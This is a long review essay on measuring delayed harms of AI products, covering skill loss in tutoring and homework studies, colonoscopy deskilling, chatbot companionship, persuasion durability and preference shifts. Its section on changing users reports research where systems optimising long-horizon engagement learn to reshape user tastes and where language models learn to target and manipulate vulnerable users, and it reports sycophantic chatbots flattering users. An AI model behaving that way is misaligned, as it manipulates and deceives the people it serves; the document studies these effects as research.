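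Trattner, writing about tools that help people check facts, describes how to design such a test. It should use new questions, so that people can't rely on remembered answers, and come after a delay. It should also distinguish losing a tool's help from being harmed by having used it. A student who scores 90% with an AI tutor and 70% without it loses 20 points when the tutor is taken away, but might have scored 70% without ever having used it. Only a comparison with students who didn't have the tutor can show whether it did any harm.

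What those other students do also matters. Suppose every student starts at 50% and reaches 60% after practising with the tutor or 70% after practising alone, but stays at 50% without practice. The tutor then harms students who would have practised alone and helps those who would not have practised at all. The company would need both comparison groups and a rough estimate of how many of its customers are of each kind.

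An immediate test can also miss harm. Psychologists have long known that easy practice can produce good results on the day that don't last, while people often remember what they learn through harder practice for longer. The few undergraduates who let AI write their essays scored 0.29 standard deviations above the control group on the first test and 0.24 below it a week later. With so few people, this reversal could easily be chance, but it is a reason to test again after at least a week. The company should test different students each time, because taking a test is also practice.

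A lower score isn't always a reason to stop a release. Goedecke argues that companies pay software engineers to deliver working code, not to learn. By that standard, losing a skill that AI will always supply is like losing the ability to do long division. Liu and colleagues reply that some of these skills are needed to learn others, since a child who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. Programmers who can't find bugs also can't reliably check an AI's work. The company releasing the AI would have to decide in advance which skills its users still need.

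### How long a loss lasts

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, and they say it is unknown whether the loss lasts for hours or days. The duration affects how much loss builds up with daily use. Suppose each daily session lowers a person's score by 6 points. If 90% of any accumulated loss disappears overnight, the loss measured after each session levels off at 6.7 points. If only 20% disappears overnight, it eventually reaches 30 points. A test right after the first session would show a 6-point loss in both cases, but a test the next morning, before the person used the AI again, would show a loss of 0.6 points in the first case and 4.8 in the second.

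Longer follow-ups are rare. Fan describes a 120-person trial by André Barcaui in which people who studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later than people who studied in traditional ways. This suggests that a gap can last for weeks, but the trial covered only one episode of learning and doesn't show what happens to someone who uses a chatbot every day.

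Trattner describes a four-week study by Rani and colleagues in which people repeatedly discussed the truth of claims with an AI. Just after using the AI, they judged new claims alone, and their accuracy fell from week to week. The study had no comparison group without the AI, so we can't tell whether the AI or something else, such as boredom, caused the decline.

Even these studies are short compared with a year of ordinary use. With longer use, the loss of skill could grow, because people who find it harder to work alone may turn to the AI more often. It could also shrink as people learn when to think for themselves instead of relying on the AI.

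The trials also provide little evidence about whether experts lose skills they already have. Over half the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls the group "mostly junior". But all of them were learning something new, so the study measured failure to acquire a skill. A skill built up over decades may take much longer to lose, and a test after an hour or a week could miss the loss completely. Trattner cites research on airline automation, which found that pilots' navigation and recall of procedures deteriorated when they rarely practised them. For AI, the evidence about established experts comes mainly from observational studies of professionals such as doctors.

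There is even less evidence on recovery. None of the main trials had people who had fallen behind practice without AI and then tested them again. Of these trials, only the 211-student one retested people a week later, and its AI group had been ahead to begin with. A company could fill this gap cheaply by adding one unassisted practice session and a second test for everyone in its trial. If the students who had used the tutor caught up within an hour, the company would have much less to fear from discovering the harm late.

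## Controlled experiments on preferences and beliefs

A maths test has right answers, so researchers can use it to detect a loss of skill that the student hasn't noticed, but they have no comparable test for what a person should want. They usually ask people how satisfied they are, and a product that changes what people want can also change how satisfied they say they are.

### Why satisfaction scores can miss the harm

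Suppose a woman spends most evenings with friends and rates those evenings 8 out of 10. She would rate an evening with an AI companion 3, but she starts using one anyway. After six months, she rates an evening with friends 4 and an evening with the companion 8, so she spends most evenings with the companion. Her evenings are as good as before by her current tastes, but they have fallen from 8 to 3 by her original tastes. A satisfaction survey would record only her current ratings, so it would show no loss.

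*Affective AI Safety* compares such changes to what philosophers call adaptive preferences, wants that people adjust to fit their circumstances. The new feelings seem to be the person's own, and someone who has stopped caring about a thing may not notice the loss, so a company can't rely on complaints either.

But someone who gave up television for a choir and grew to love singing would produce the same numbers, and few people would call that harm. A change in preferences is worrying when something else is wrong too, such as the person becoming lonelier or regretting the change after a month away from the product. Controlled trials can show whether the product caused a change, but somebody still has to judge whether the change was bad.

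### When changing the user pays

A system can increase its reward by changing its users, even if nobody designed it to. Write θₜ for a user's preferences in week t and aₜ for what the system shows that week. The user's engagement is r(θₜ, aₜ). What the user sees also affects what they want next, so θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ). A short-sighted system picks whatever gets the most engagement this week. A system with a long horizon maximizes the total:

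r(θ₁, a₁) + γ r(θ₂, a₂) + γ² r(θ₃, a₃) + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later weeks count. Because a₁ affects θ₂, the system can sometimes raise the total by first showing something less engaging that makes the user easier to engage later.

Suppose a new user of a video site would watch, each week, either 60 minutes of documentaries or 40 minutes of clips designed to make people angry. After four weeks of the clips, the user has developed a taste for them and watches 90 minutes a week. The table shows total viewing in minutes, counting all weeks equally.

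| Period | Only documentaries | Only angry clips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 60 | 40 |
| 4 weeks | 240 | 160 |
| 7 weeks | 420 | 430 |
| 52 weeks | 3,120 | 4,480 |

A system that plans a month ahead shows documentaries, and one that plans seven weeks ahead shows angry clips. A learning algorithm can find the second strategy just by trying different sequences and keeping the ones with the highest totals, without any concept of manipulation.

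In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed using past data to predict, before a new recommender is released, how it would change people's preferences, and penalizing changes outside a range the designers consider safe. In their simulations, this method avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement.

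Deciding which changes are safe has proved hard. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can influence what people want. All eight either allowed undesirable influence or were too cautious. For example, one simple definition has the system serve the user's original tastes, so it can never introduce anyone to singing. Another has it serve their final tastes, which rewards it for giving them tastes that are easy to satisfy.

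Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally, which would barely affect an average over all users.

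This work shows that the incentive exists, but not that commercial chatbots act on it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, in which people compare replies within a single session and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This method has a very short horizon, so it doesn't directly reward a change in the user that brings a benefit next month. It doesn't discourage one either, because regret or dependence that appears weeks later never enters the training data. Even if it did, the developer would struggle to tell which of several hundred replies had caused it.

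A company can accidentally reintroduce optimization over a long horizon. If it compares versions of its chatbot by how many people still use them after six months and keeps the winner each time, it selects for anything that keeps people coming back, including dependence. The long experiments that platforms use to catch delayed effects are safer for checking a chatbot than for choosing which version to keep.

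### X's feed, switched on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment comparing X's algorithmic and chronological feeds, without the company's help. It is the best evidence that a commercial recommender changes what people think.

Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, reports that people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize policy issues favoured by Republicans, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party loyalty and hostility toward the other party didn't change. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (HSG, 2026), an account from the University of St Gallen, where Hodler works, suggests that these deeper identities may take much longer than seven weeks to shift.

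Turning the algorithm off did not produce an opposite change, but this was tested on a different group of people, who were already using the algorithm before the study began. An outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) points out that they may have differed from the chronological users in ways that affected how they responded.

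*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) attributes the missing reversal partly to the activist accounts that people started following under the algorithm and kept afterwards. If this is right, people who turned the algorithm off were still exposed to much of the content it had recommended. The company could address that by helping people review the accounts they follow, but this would help much less if the opinions themselves persisted. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could switch the algorithm on for users with chronological feeds, switch it off again for a random half, and remove the newly followed accounts for some of them.

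Earlier experiments turned off the algorithms on other platforms and found little political effect. Given this result, they may have started too late, after the algorithms had already shaped whom people followed. Another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks differences between the platforms also matter. Nobody knows whether the shift on X would grow or fade over several years.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* found that hostile posts made people angrier, but the increase was no longer detectable after the experiment. This is evidence that not all of a feed's effects on people accumulate. The extra anger also had no measurable effect on how often people opened X, so a company that tracked only usage would have missed it while it lasted.

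### Four weeks with a chatbot

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, some effects faded while others appeared to grow. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more. A developer relying on first impressions would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions a month later.

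Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants said how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and their sadness rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, somewhat faster with warmer chatbots. But most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have reflected saying goodbye more than steadily growing dependence. Meanwhile, people felt less understood by the chatbot each week.

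The trial also provides some evidence of effects that a one-day test would miss. In a parallel experiment, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. The table shows how much the warm chatbots changed people's answers, compared with the cold ones.

| Outcome (100-point scale) | After four weeks of conversations | A month after one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +1.3 (not significant) |
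| Belief that AI is really conscious | +4.9 | +0.9 (not significant) |

These changes seem to take repeated exposure, but the experiment can't rule out that a single conversation had an effect that wore off before the second survey.

Before and after the four weeks, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being. Reassuringly, the warm chatbots made no detectable difference compared with the cold ones. The estimated effect on emotional health was almost exactly zero, and the data were precise enough to make an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations unlikely. People assigned to discuss emotional topics ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. This seems to be mainly because the political group improved, so the emotional group may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed.

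Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose ratings over a month showed them wanting the chatbot more but liking it less, a pattern associated with addiction. They found it in 23% of participants. For every 23 people who used a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. This difference between the groups is more informative than the 23%, because the researchers classified people by whether two sets of ratings rose or fell. Some people would fit the pattern by chance, and most of them may have had no problem.

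In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot finished the trial lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for where they had started on each measure.

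The trial's best-known result, the link between longer chatbot use and loneliness, is correlational because participants decided for themselves how long to talk. Someone having a bad month might both feel lonelier and turn to a chatbot more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the time of year.

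The March 2025 version of the paper also reported that, after adjusting for time spent, people with the voice chatbots ended up less lonely and less dependent than people with text. This adjustment can mislead because the voices affected how long people talked. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who talked for six minutes therefore sets typical voice users against unusually keen text users, which is not a fair test of the voice. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

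Average daily use hardly changed over the four weeks. This is weak evidence against escalating use, because participants were not free to stop and most seem to have done little more than the required five minutes.

People's view of a chatbot can also take a few weeks to settle. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 110 people who already had AI companions as they talked to a plain, unfamiliar chatbot once a week. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. A first session is therefore a poor guide to the relationship experienced users may form with a new product.

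### Flattery

Some effects of flattery appear within one conversation. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a flattering AI made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

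In one experiment, reported in a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a more balanced chatbot. After eight rounds of conversation, people in the flattery group rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again, so both user ratings and repeat visits would have favoured the version that made people less willing to make amends. The experiment measured these attitudes only on the day, so it can't show whether people apologized a week later.

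*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, many of which involved doing something unwise, such as neglecting sleep.

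People usually preferred advice from friends and family to advice from a chatbot, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with a flattering chatbot than with a neutral one. The difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks. The flattery group also felt increasingly well understood by the chatbot, even though it had no memory of earlier conversations.

They were also less satisfied with their real social lives, at 5.51 points compared with 5.70, a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. They did not spend less time with other people. People felt better right after talking to the flattering chatbot than after talking to the others, but over the three weeks it had no detectable effect on their general emotional well-being or on how well they felt other people understood them. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is unknown whether the effects would grow or level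 off over months.

This finding is fairly hopeful for companies, because a three-week trial can fit before a major release and, with about 400 people in each group, has a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. But users may prefer the version that fails the trial. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 55% chose the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

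### How long persuasion lasts

If a chatbot changes someone's mind about a policy, most of the change seems to disappear within weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for particular positions in conversations with British adults, which lasted nine minutes on average. When they followed up with participants in one experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

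Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people's opinions by 12.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite human debaters. When the researchers retested people five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, about 15% of its original size.

This is good evidence that one conversation with a persuasive AI doesn't permanently change people's politics, though the effect may not fade completely. If it kept shrinking by about 60% a month, as in the first study's only follow-up, about 1% would be left after five months. The second study found more than ten times that. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and participants, but it suggests that a small part of the effect fades much more slowly than the rest. Both studies also tested isolated conversations,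 and the opinions of someone who discusses politics with the same chatbot every week might never have time to drift back.

Other beliefs may be more stable. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, found that one conversation with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction was undiminished two months later. The lasting effect was welcome because the AI was correcting a false belief with facts, but we have no strong reason to think that only changes toward true beliefs last this long.

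In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor initially corrected misconceptions better than a textbook did, but much of its lead had disappeared after two months. Both groups still held more accurate beliefs than people who had used neither.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in people's moral judgments had not faded after two weeks. About 50 people each talked to a neutral chatbot and to one that tried to change their moral judgments. On an index of movement in the intended direction, the persuasive chatbot scored 0.107 higher than the neutral one immediately afterwards and 0.128 higher two weeks later. The increase could easily be due to chance in such a small study, and the later difference was only narrowly significant.

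Besides changing what people believe, AI could make them worse at forming beliefs. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani et al., 2025), a four-week study, measured how well people could tell true claims from false ones before and after each session with an AI. Accuracy fell by 3.5 percentage points per step of the study when measured before the sessions, and by 7.7 points when measured after them. The steeper fall right after using the AI suggests that part of the decline came from tiredness or short-term reliance, which might pass by the next day.

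Long follow-ups are still unusual. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveyed this research and found that nearly all experiments measured people's opinions immediately after the conversation. Most published figures for AI persuasion therefore describe its effect at or near its peak.

### Simulated children

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used simulated users because researchers can't ethically give children a companion they suspect is harmful and wait to see what happens. Their software invents a scene for each day, updates the simulated child's psychological state, and scores the companion's behaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 is safest.

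The study tested six models on 24 kinds of risk, such as encouraging dependence or confusing a young child about what is alive. Each combination of model and risk was tested with three simulated users who differed in vulnerability, in age groups from 3 to 29. This produced 432 trials of 30 days each, or 12,960 simulated days.

Their 30-day measure checks each day whether a trial's average score so far is at least as high as its first-day score. If a companion scores 3 on each of the first three days and 2 on the fourth, its average drops to 2.75 and the trial no longer counts as maintaining its safety. By day 30, between 38% and 56% of trials still counted as maintaining their safety, depending on the model. The researchers then average the daily percentage over the month and treat a low result as a sign that short tests would miss risks. Results by age group ranged from 51.3 for teenagers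 to 56.1 for users aged 19 to 29. The daily percentage had almost stopped falling by day 20, so the researchers recommend simulations of at least 20 days.

This measure can fall even if the companion never gets worse. Suppose a companion scores 4 on nine days out of ten and 2 on the other, at random. A trial that begins with a 4 drops below its starting point on the first bad day and can never recover, because 4 is the maximum. By day 30, only about 14% of trials would still count as maintaining their safety. Even without a maximum score, random variation would put about half the trials below their first day. Shen and colleagues found percentages close to half, so their measure alone is weak evidence that the companions became less safe over time. The average score on each day would be easier to interpret, because it would stay level if nothing was changing.

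The deeper limitation is that no child took part. The scores measure the companion's behavior, and the simulated child's reactions come from the software's assumptions about how children develop. If the software assumes that repeated reassurance makes a child more dependent, the results will show dependence whether or not real children react that way. The thirty simulated days also leave out most of what happens to a real child in a month, such as lessons, arguments with friends, and parents taking the tablet away.

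Simulations are still useful for finding bad replies before any child sees them, and for deciding what a human study should measure. They would deserve more trust if researchers tested them against completed trials. For example, a simulation of the experiment by Kirk and colleagues should show the warm chatbots losing their appeal over four weeks, and attachment peaking at moderate warmth. A simulator that reproduced both results without having seen them would be a better guide to how children respond than an untested one, although it would have been tested on adults.

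## Studies of AI in ordinary use over months and years

In the controlled trials on skills and beliefs, people used AI for seven weeks at most. Studies lasting a school year or longer have mostly followed people who took up AI on their own. These studies show how people really use it, but they make it harder to tell what the AI caused.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

The most detailed evidence on timing comes from a county in central China. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) compared 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 by when they started using generative AI. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of results from monthly closed-book exams, as well as homework scores and the time between opening an assignment and handing it in. In June 2025 the bureau surveyed the students about when they had first used AI. Reported use had risen from close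 to zero in 2022 to about 80%, and was mostly of general-purpose chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

For each student who adopted AI, the researchers took the change in scores since the month before adoption and subtracted the change over the same months among students who never adopted it. If a student's average fell from 100 to 78 between September and March, while the average among non-adopters fell from 100 to 98, the estimated effect of AI would be a loss of 20 points. This estimate is right only if the two groups' scores would have changed by the same amount without AI. Their scores did move together before adoption, when their exam averages differed by about 0.2%.

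Within about six months of AI adoption, homework scores were 18% higher and an assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but monthly exam scores were 20% lower. The drop in exam scores was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then levelled off.

Part of that growth probably came from students learning to use the tools. Bastani and colleagues found a 17% loss within a single session, but their students had a chatbot that already contained the questions. The Chinese students had to work out how to get a chatbot to do their homework, and their homework times kept falling over the same six months. The exam loss grew faster than the time saved, which suggests that missed material also accumulated.

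Most of the harm was among students who appeared to have AI do their homework. More than five months after adoption, 81% of users were finishing assignments in under 50 minutes, which students without AI hardly ever did. Users who still spent 50 to 65 minutes got better homework marks than non-users and about the same exam marks. Losses on the monthly exams also rose with reported use, from about 5% for students who used AI for up to an hour a week to about 30% for those who used it for five hours or more. Students chose how much to use AI, so this is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned the hours.

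The losses on entrance exams took much longer to develop. Chinese students who had started using AI at least two years earlier scored 24% lower on the high-stakes entrance exam for senior high school and 18% lower on the one for university. The average loss across all users, many of whom had started recently, was 7% on each exam.

Losses show up late in these exams mainly because the exams cover several years of work. A student who starts using AI in January and sits the exam in June learned most of the material without it. If an exam covers three years evenly, and using AI lowers marks by 20% on anything studied with it, six months of use would lower the result by about 3% and two years by about 13%. The measured two-year losses are larger, perhaps because later topics build on earlier ones. The students had already learned less by month six, and anyone who looked at their monthly exams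 could have seen this.

### What a rollout gate would have found

If a company had released an AI homework helper to some of these students, kept a comparison group, and decided after one, six and 24 months whether to continue the release, its decisions would have depended on which results it tracked.

| Results watched | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | Starting to rise: widen | Up 18%: widen | Probably still up: widen |
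| Monthly exams | Slightly down: probably widen | Down 20%: stop | Down 14% to 21%: stop |
| Entrance exams | Little or no loss: widen | Small loss: probably widen | Down 18% to 24%: stop |

A company that relied on homework scores would never have stopped. One that relied on entrance exams would have waited even longer than the table suggests, because students sit them only in June. If the company released the helper in September, the first results would arrive nine months later, and the first students with two full years of use would sit the exam after 33 months.

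Monthly exams might have revealed the loss before month six. If the loss grew evenly, it would be about 3% after one month, which a trial with roughly 290 students in each group would have a good chance of detecting. But the company would have needed to look at the exams and know who was using the helper.

In the real county, nobody could easily link students' AI use to their exam results. The AI developers knew who used their products but had no exam results, and the education bureau didn't know which students used AI. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI lowered the county's average exam score by only 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024, because few students had started using it. Each teacher usually saw marks for only one subject, and a student's marks in a single subject fall by a fifth over six months in about 4% of cases even without AI. Students and parents saw the marks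 for every subject, but they may not have blamed a gradual decline on a tool that was raising homework marks.

The survey that linked AI use to exam results took place nearly three years after the first students said they had started using AI, and the paper came out a year after that. The harm took about six months to develop, so most of that time was a delay in detecting it.

By June 2025 the county's average had fallen by an estimated 9.9%, with further decline still to come. If 80% of students use AI and each eventually loses between 16% and 20%, the average will fall by 13% to 16%. Some of the further decline might still have been avoidable if recent adopters had gone back to doing their own homework. The researchers classified students by when they first used AI, so their results can't show how much a student recovers after giving it up.

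### How far to trust the Chinese results

Published commentary on the study has been mostly favourable, with some reservations. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls it careful and rigorous but finds the effect extraordinarily large. Monthly exam scores fell by 1.4 standard deviations. For comparison, he cites a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria, which found a gain of 0.31.

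Some of this contrast comes from averaging the scores across subjects. A student's average over seven to nine subjects varies less than the score in any one of them, so the same percentage loss equals more standard deviations. In maths alone, the loss was still very large, at 0.84 standard deviations.

The time saved also seems too small to explain the loss. Students spent two to three fewer hours a week on homework, or about 5% to 6% of their study time, yet their exam scores fell by 20%. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that the same students also used AI for other schoolwork, and that practice questions teach more per hour than other kinds of study. Both explanations are plausible, but the data don't cover the other schoolwork.

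Demombynes also suggests that something else may have both pushed students toward AI and lowered their marks. Many Chinese children live apart from parents who have moved away for work, and their schooling often suffers. If some students turned to chatbots after a parent left, the method would attribute the whole decline to AI. The researchers reply that students who don't use AI almost never lose 20% over six months. If family troubles often caused such falls, the falls should also have appeared in 2022 and 2023, when most students weren't using AI. This is a good argument against such events explaining the whole effect, but they could still explain a small part of it.

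Henkel (2026), in *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?*, points out that students reported their own AI use and that the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. The students' own teachers wrote and graded the monthly exams, but the loss was similar, at about 23%, on exams that were the same across the county.

Errors in the reported starting dates matter more here because they affect the timing. If students had given dates that were too late, their marks would have begun to fall before their reported first use, and there is no sign of this. If they gave dates that were too early, such as the day they registered an account, the harm would look slower than it was, so some of the six-month build-up could be an error of memory.

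The earliest dates are harder to explain. The researchers report a loss of around 25% in early 2023 among students who said they had started five months before, in the autumn of 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022 and was banned in mainland China, although some students reached it through a VPN. Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the survey, came out in August 2023. It's hard to see what many of these students could have been using in September or October 2022. They may have misremembered, or counted older homework apps as AI. But if they started later than they said, the result is stranger, because they lost around 25% in less than five months.

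The two-year figures for the entrance exams also depend on early starters. A student who had used AI for two years by June 2025 must have started by June 2023, before Doubao existed and when few students in the county used AI. Each student sits each entrance exam only once, so the researchers couldn't track how the same student's loss grew over two years. They compared students who had started at different times, and those students may have differed in other ways. They also couldn't check whether the groups' scores had been moving in parallel beforehand, which they did check for the monthly exams.

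Two other results make the slow build-up more believable. University applicants who used AI had done no worse than non-users on the senior high school exam in 2022. In June 2025, long-term users had lost about as much on the monthly exams as on the entrance exams, while users as a whole had lost more on the monthly exams. We would expect this pattern if the entrance exams take longer to reflect the same loss of learning.

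The harm also shrank over calendar time. Students who had used AI for five months were losing about 25% in early 2023 but about 16% by June 2025. The loss shrank similarly in a fixed group who said they had started in October 2022, so a change in who was adopting AI doesn't seem to explain it. Students or teachers may have adapted. A company that used the 2023 result to predict the loss for students starting in 2025 would have overestimated it by more than half.

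The essay *the 50 percent problem* warns against expecting the problem to fade, because companies now market students AI agents that can complete whole assignments, and the number of users has probably grown. The county's figures support the claim that more students are using AI. The loss per user fell by about a third, but the average loss across all students nearly tripled between the first two school years and June 2025 because many more of them were using AI.

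The essay also disputes the idea that AI helps students who use it "intelligently". A graph in the paper seems to show unusually high exam marks among AI users who spent 75 minutes or more on an assignment, but Strömberg told the essay's author that this group had only 20 students, each in a single month. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, only four ever spent more than 65 minutes. There is better evidence that careful users avoid harm, because the group that spent 50 to 65 minutes was larger and had average marks before adopting AI. These students may still have had stricter parents or known more about how to study with a chatbot.

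The study is good evidence that having AI do their homework substantially lowers students' exam results within months. The exact size of the loss is less certain, and the two-year figures are the least certain.

### Word problems on an American maths platform

A second large study, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), used a different approach and found a much slower change. It covered ALEKS, an online maths programme with more than four million students a year. The researchers didn't know which students used AI, so they compared two kinds of problem. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem is much harder to give to a chatbot because it requires reading a plot and moving things around on the screen. If students were using AI to skip the work, they should have sped up on word problems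 but not on graph problems.

After ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 2.8% a quarter, and by 26.9% over eleven quarters (95% confidence interval about 19% to 34%). The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in Grade 5. The researchers suggest that older students have more freedom to use AI while they study.

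Students also sped up on word problems in a separate test that colleges use to place them in maths courses, but only when they took it unsupervised. This makes it unlikely that they had simply become quicker at word problems.

To measure learning, the researchers used questions that the placement test assigned at random. They looked at the supervised version of a second test, which students usually take after a period of practice. Over eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 44%.

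A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer is a smaller fall in the percentage of correct answers. Students who used to get 70% of word problems right would now get about 64%. The interval runs from about 57% to just under 70%, so the true loss could be serious or almost nothing. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%, presumably because students were using AI during the test.

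One quarter of data would have revealed very little:

| | Before ChatGPT | After 1 quarter | After 11 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on an eight-minute word problem | 8 min | 7 min 47 s | 5 min 51 s |
| Correct answers under supervision, starting from 70% | 70% | 69.5% | 64% |

A team that saw students finish 13 seconds faster would have had little reason to worry, and might have been pleased. It could not have detected the change in correct answers, because the supervised sample had only about 300 answers a quarter, and detecting a fall from 70% to 69.5% would take about 110,000 answers for each kind of problem. The quarterly figures come from a model that assumes the change grew at a steady rate, so the actual change in the first quarter may have been different.

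Some students may have been harmed quickly even though the average loss grew slowly. The Chinese researchers counted months from each student's first use of AI, but the ALEKS researchers counted quarters from ChatGPT's release. In the ALEKS data, much of the growth probably came from more students using AI each term. A student who copied every answer in 2025 might have lost as much in the first term as the average student appeared to lose over nearly three years.

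The evidence on learning is weaker than the evidence on study time. The two datasets cover different groups of students, so nobody can show that the same students who rushed through their practice later did worse on the test. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use plausibly explains why scores fell under supervision and rose without it. But two causes could together produce the same pattern. For example, weaker reading after the pandemic school closures might have lowered scores on word problems, while AI raised them when students were unsupervised. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although a finding that students are learning less on the platform doesn't obviously promote it.

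The same problem affects ALEKS, which chooses what to teach next from a student's answers. A student who pastes in correct answers from an AI may move on to harder topics too soon. A company that used those answers to check for harm would be relying on data the AI had already distorted.

### Colonoscopies without AI

School studies mostly measure a failure to learn, while the best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have is from Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp detector at the end of 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after, all performed without AI. The share of patients in whom the doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

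A clinic that looked only at procedures done with the AI on might have seen nothing wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomized trial in which a similar tool raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, and another in which the rate rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. The tool can help patients while doctors are using it and still make the doctors perform worse when they work without it.

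The main objection to the Polish study is that the doctors' workload rose, from 795 colonoscopies in the first three months to 1,382 in the next three, counting those with AI. Tired or rushed doctors may miss more growths, and the study had no comparison group of equally busy doctors without the tool. The confidence interval is also probably too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if all 1,443 patients were independent, but only 19 doctors examined them, and a few doctors performing worse than usual that winter could account for much of the drop in detection.

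Even if AI caused the fall, the study gives little evidence of when it began. The 22.4% is an average over three months, so the loss could have appeared in the first week or grown throughout. It could also have reversed in the fourth month. A rapid fall would suggest that the doctors had become less watchful without the AI's prompts, since people rarely forget within weeks a skill they have practised thousands of times. Doctors might also recover their vigilance faster than they could relearn lost knowledge.

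Sánchez searched four medical databases in July and August 2026, but the review's evidence that doctors' unassisted detection declines still comes from this single before-and-after study. Sánchez treats the finding as a reason for further research and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are. The comparison would be much stronger if some clinics adopted the tool later than others and researchers tracked both groups month by month, as the Chinese researchers did with students.

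### A year with AI companions

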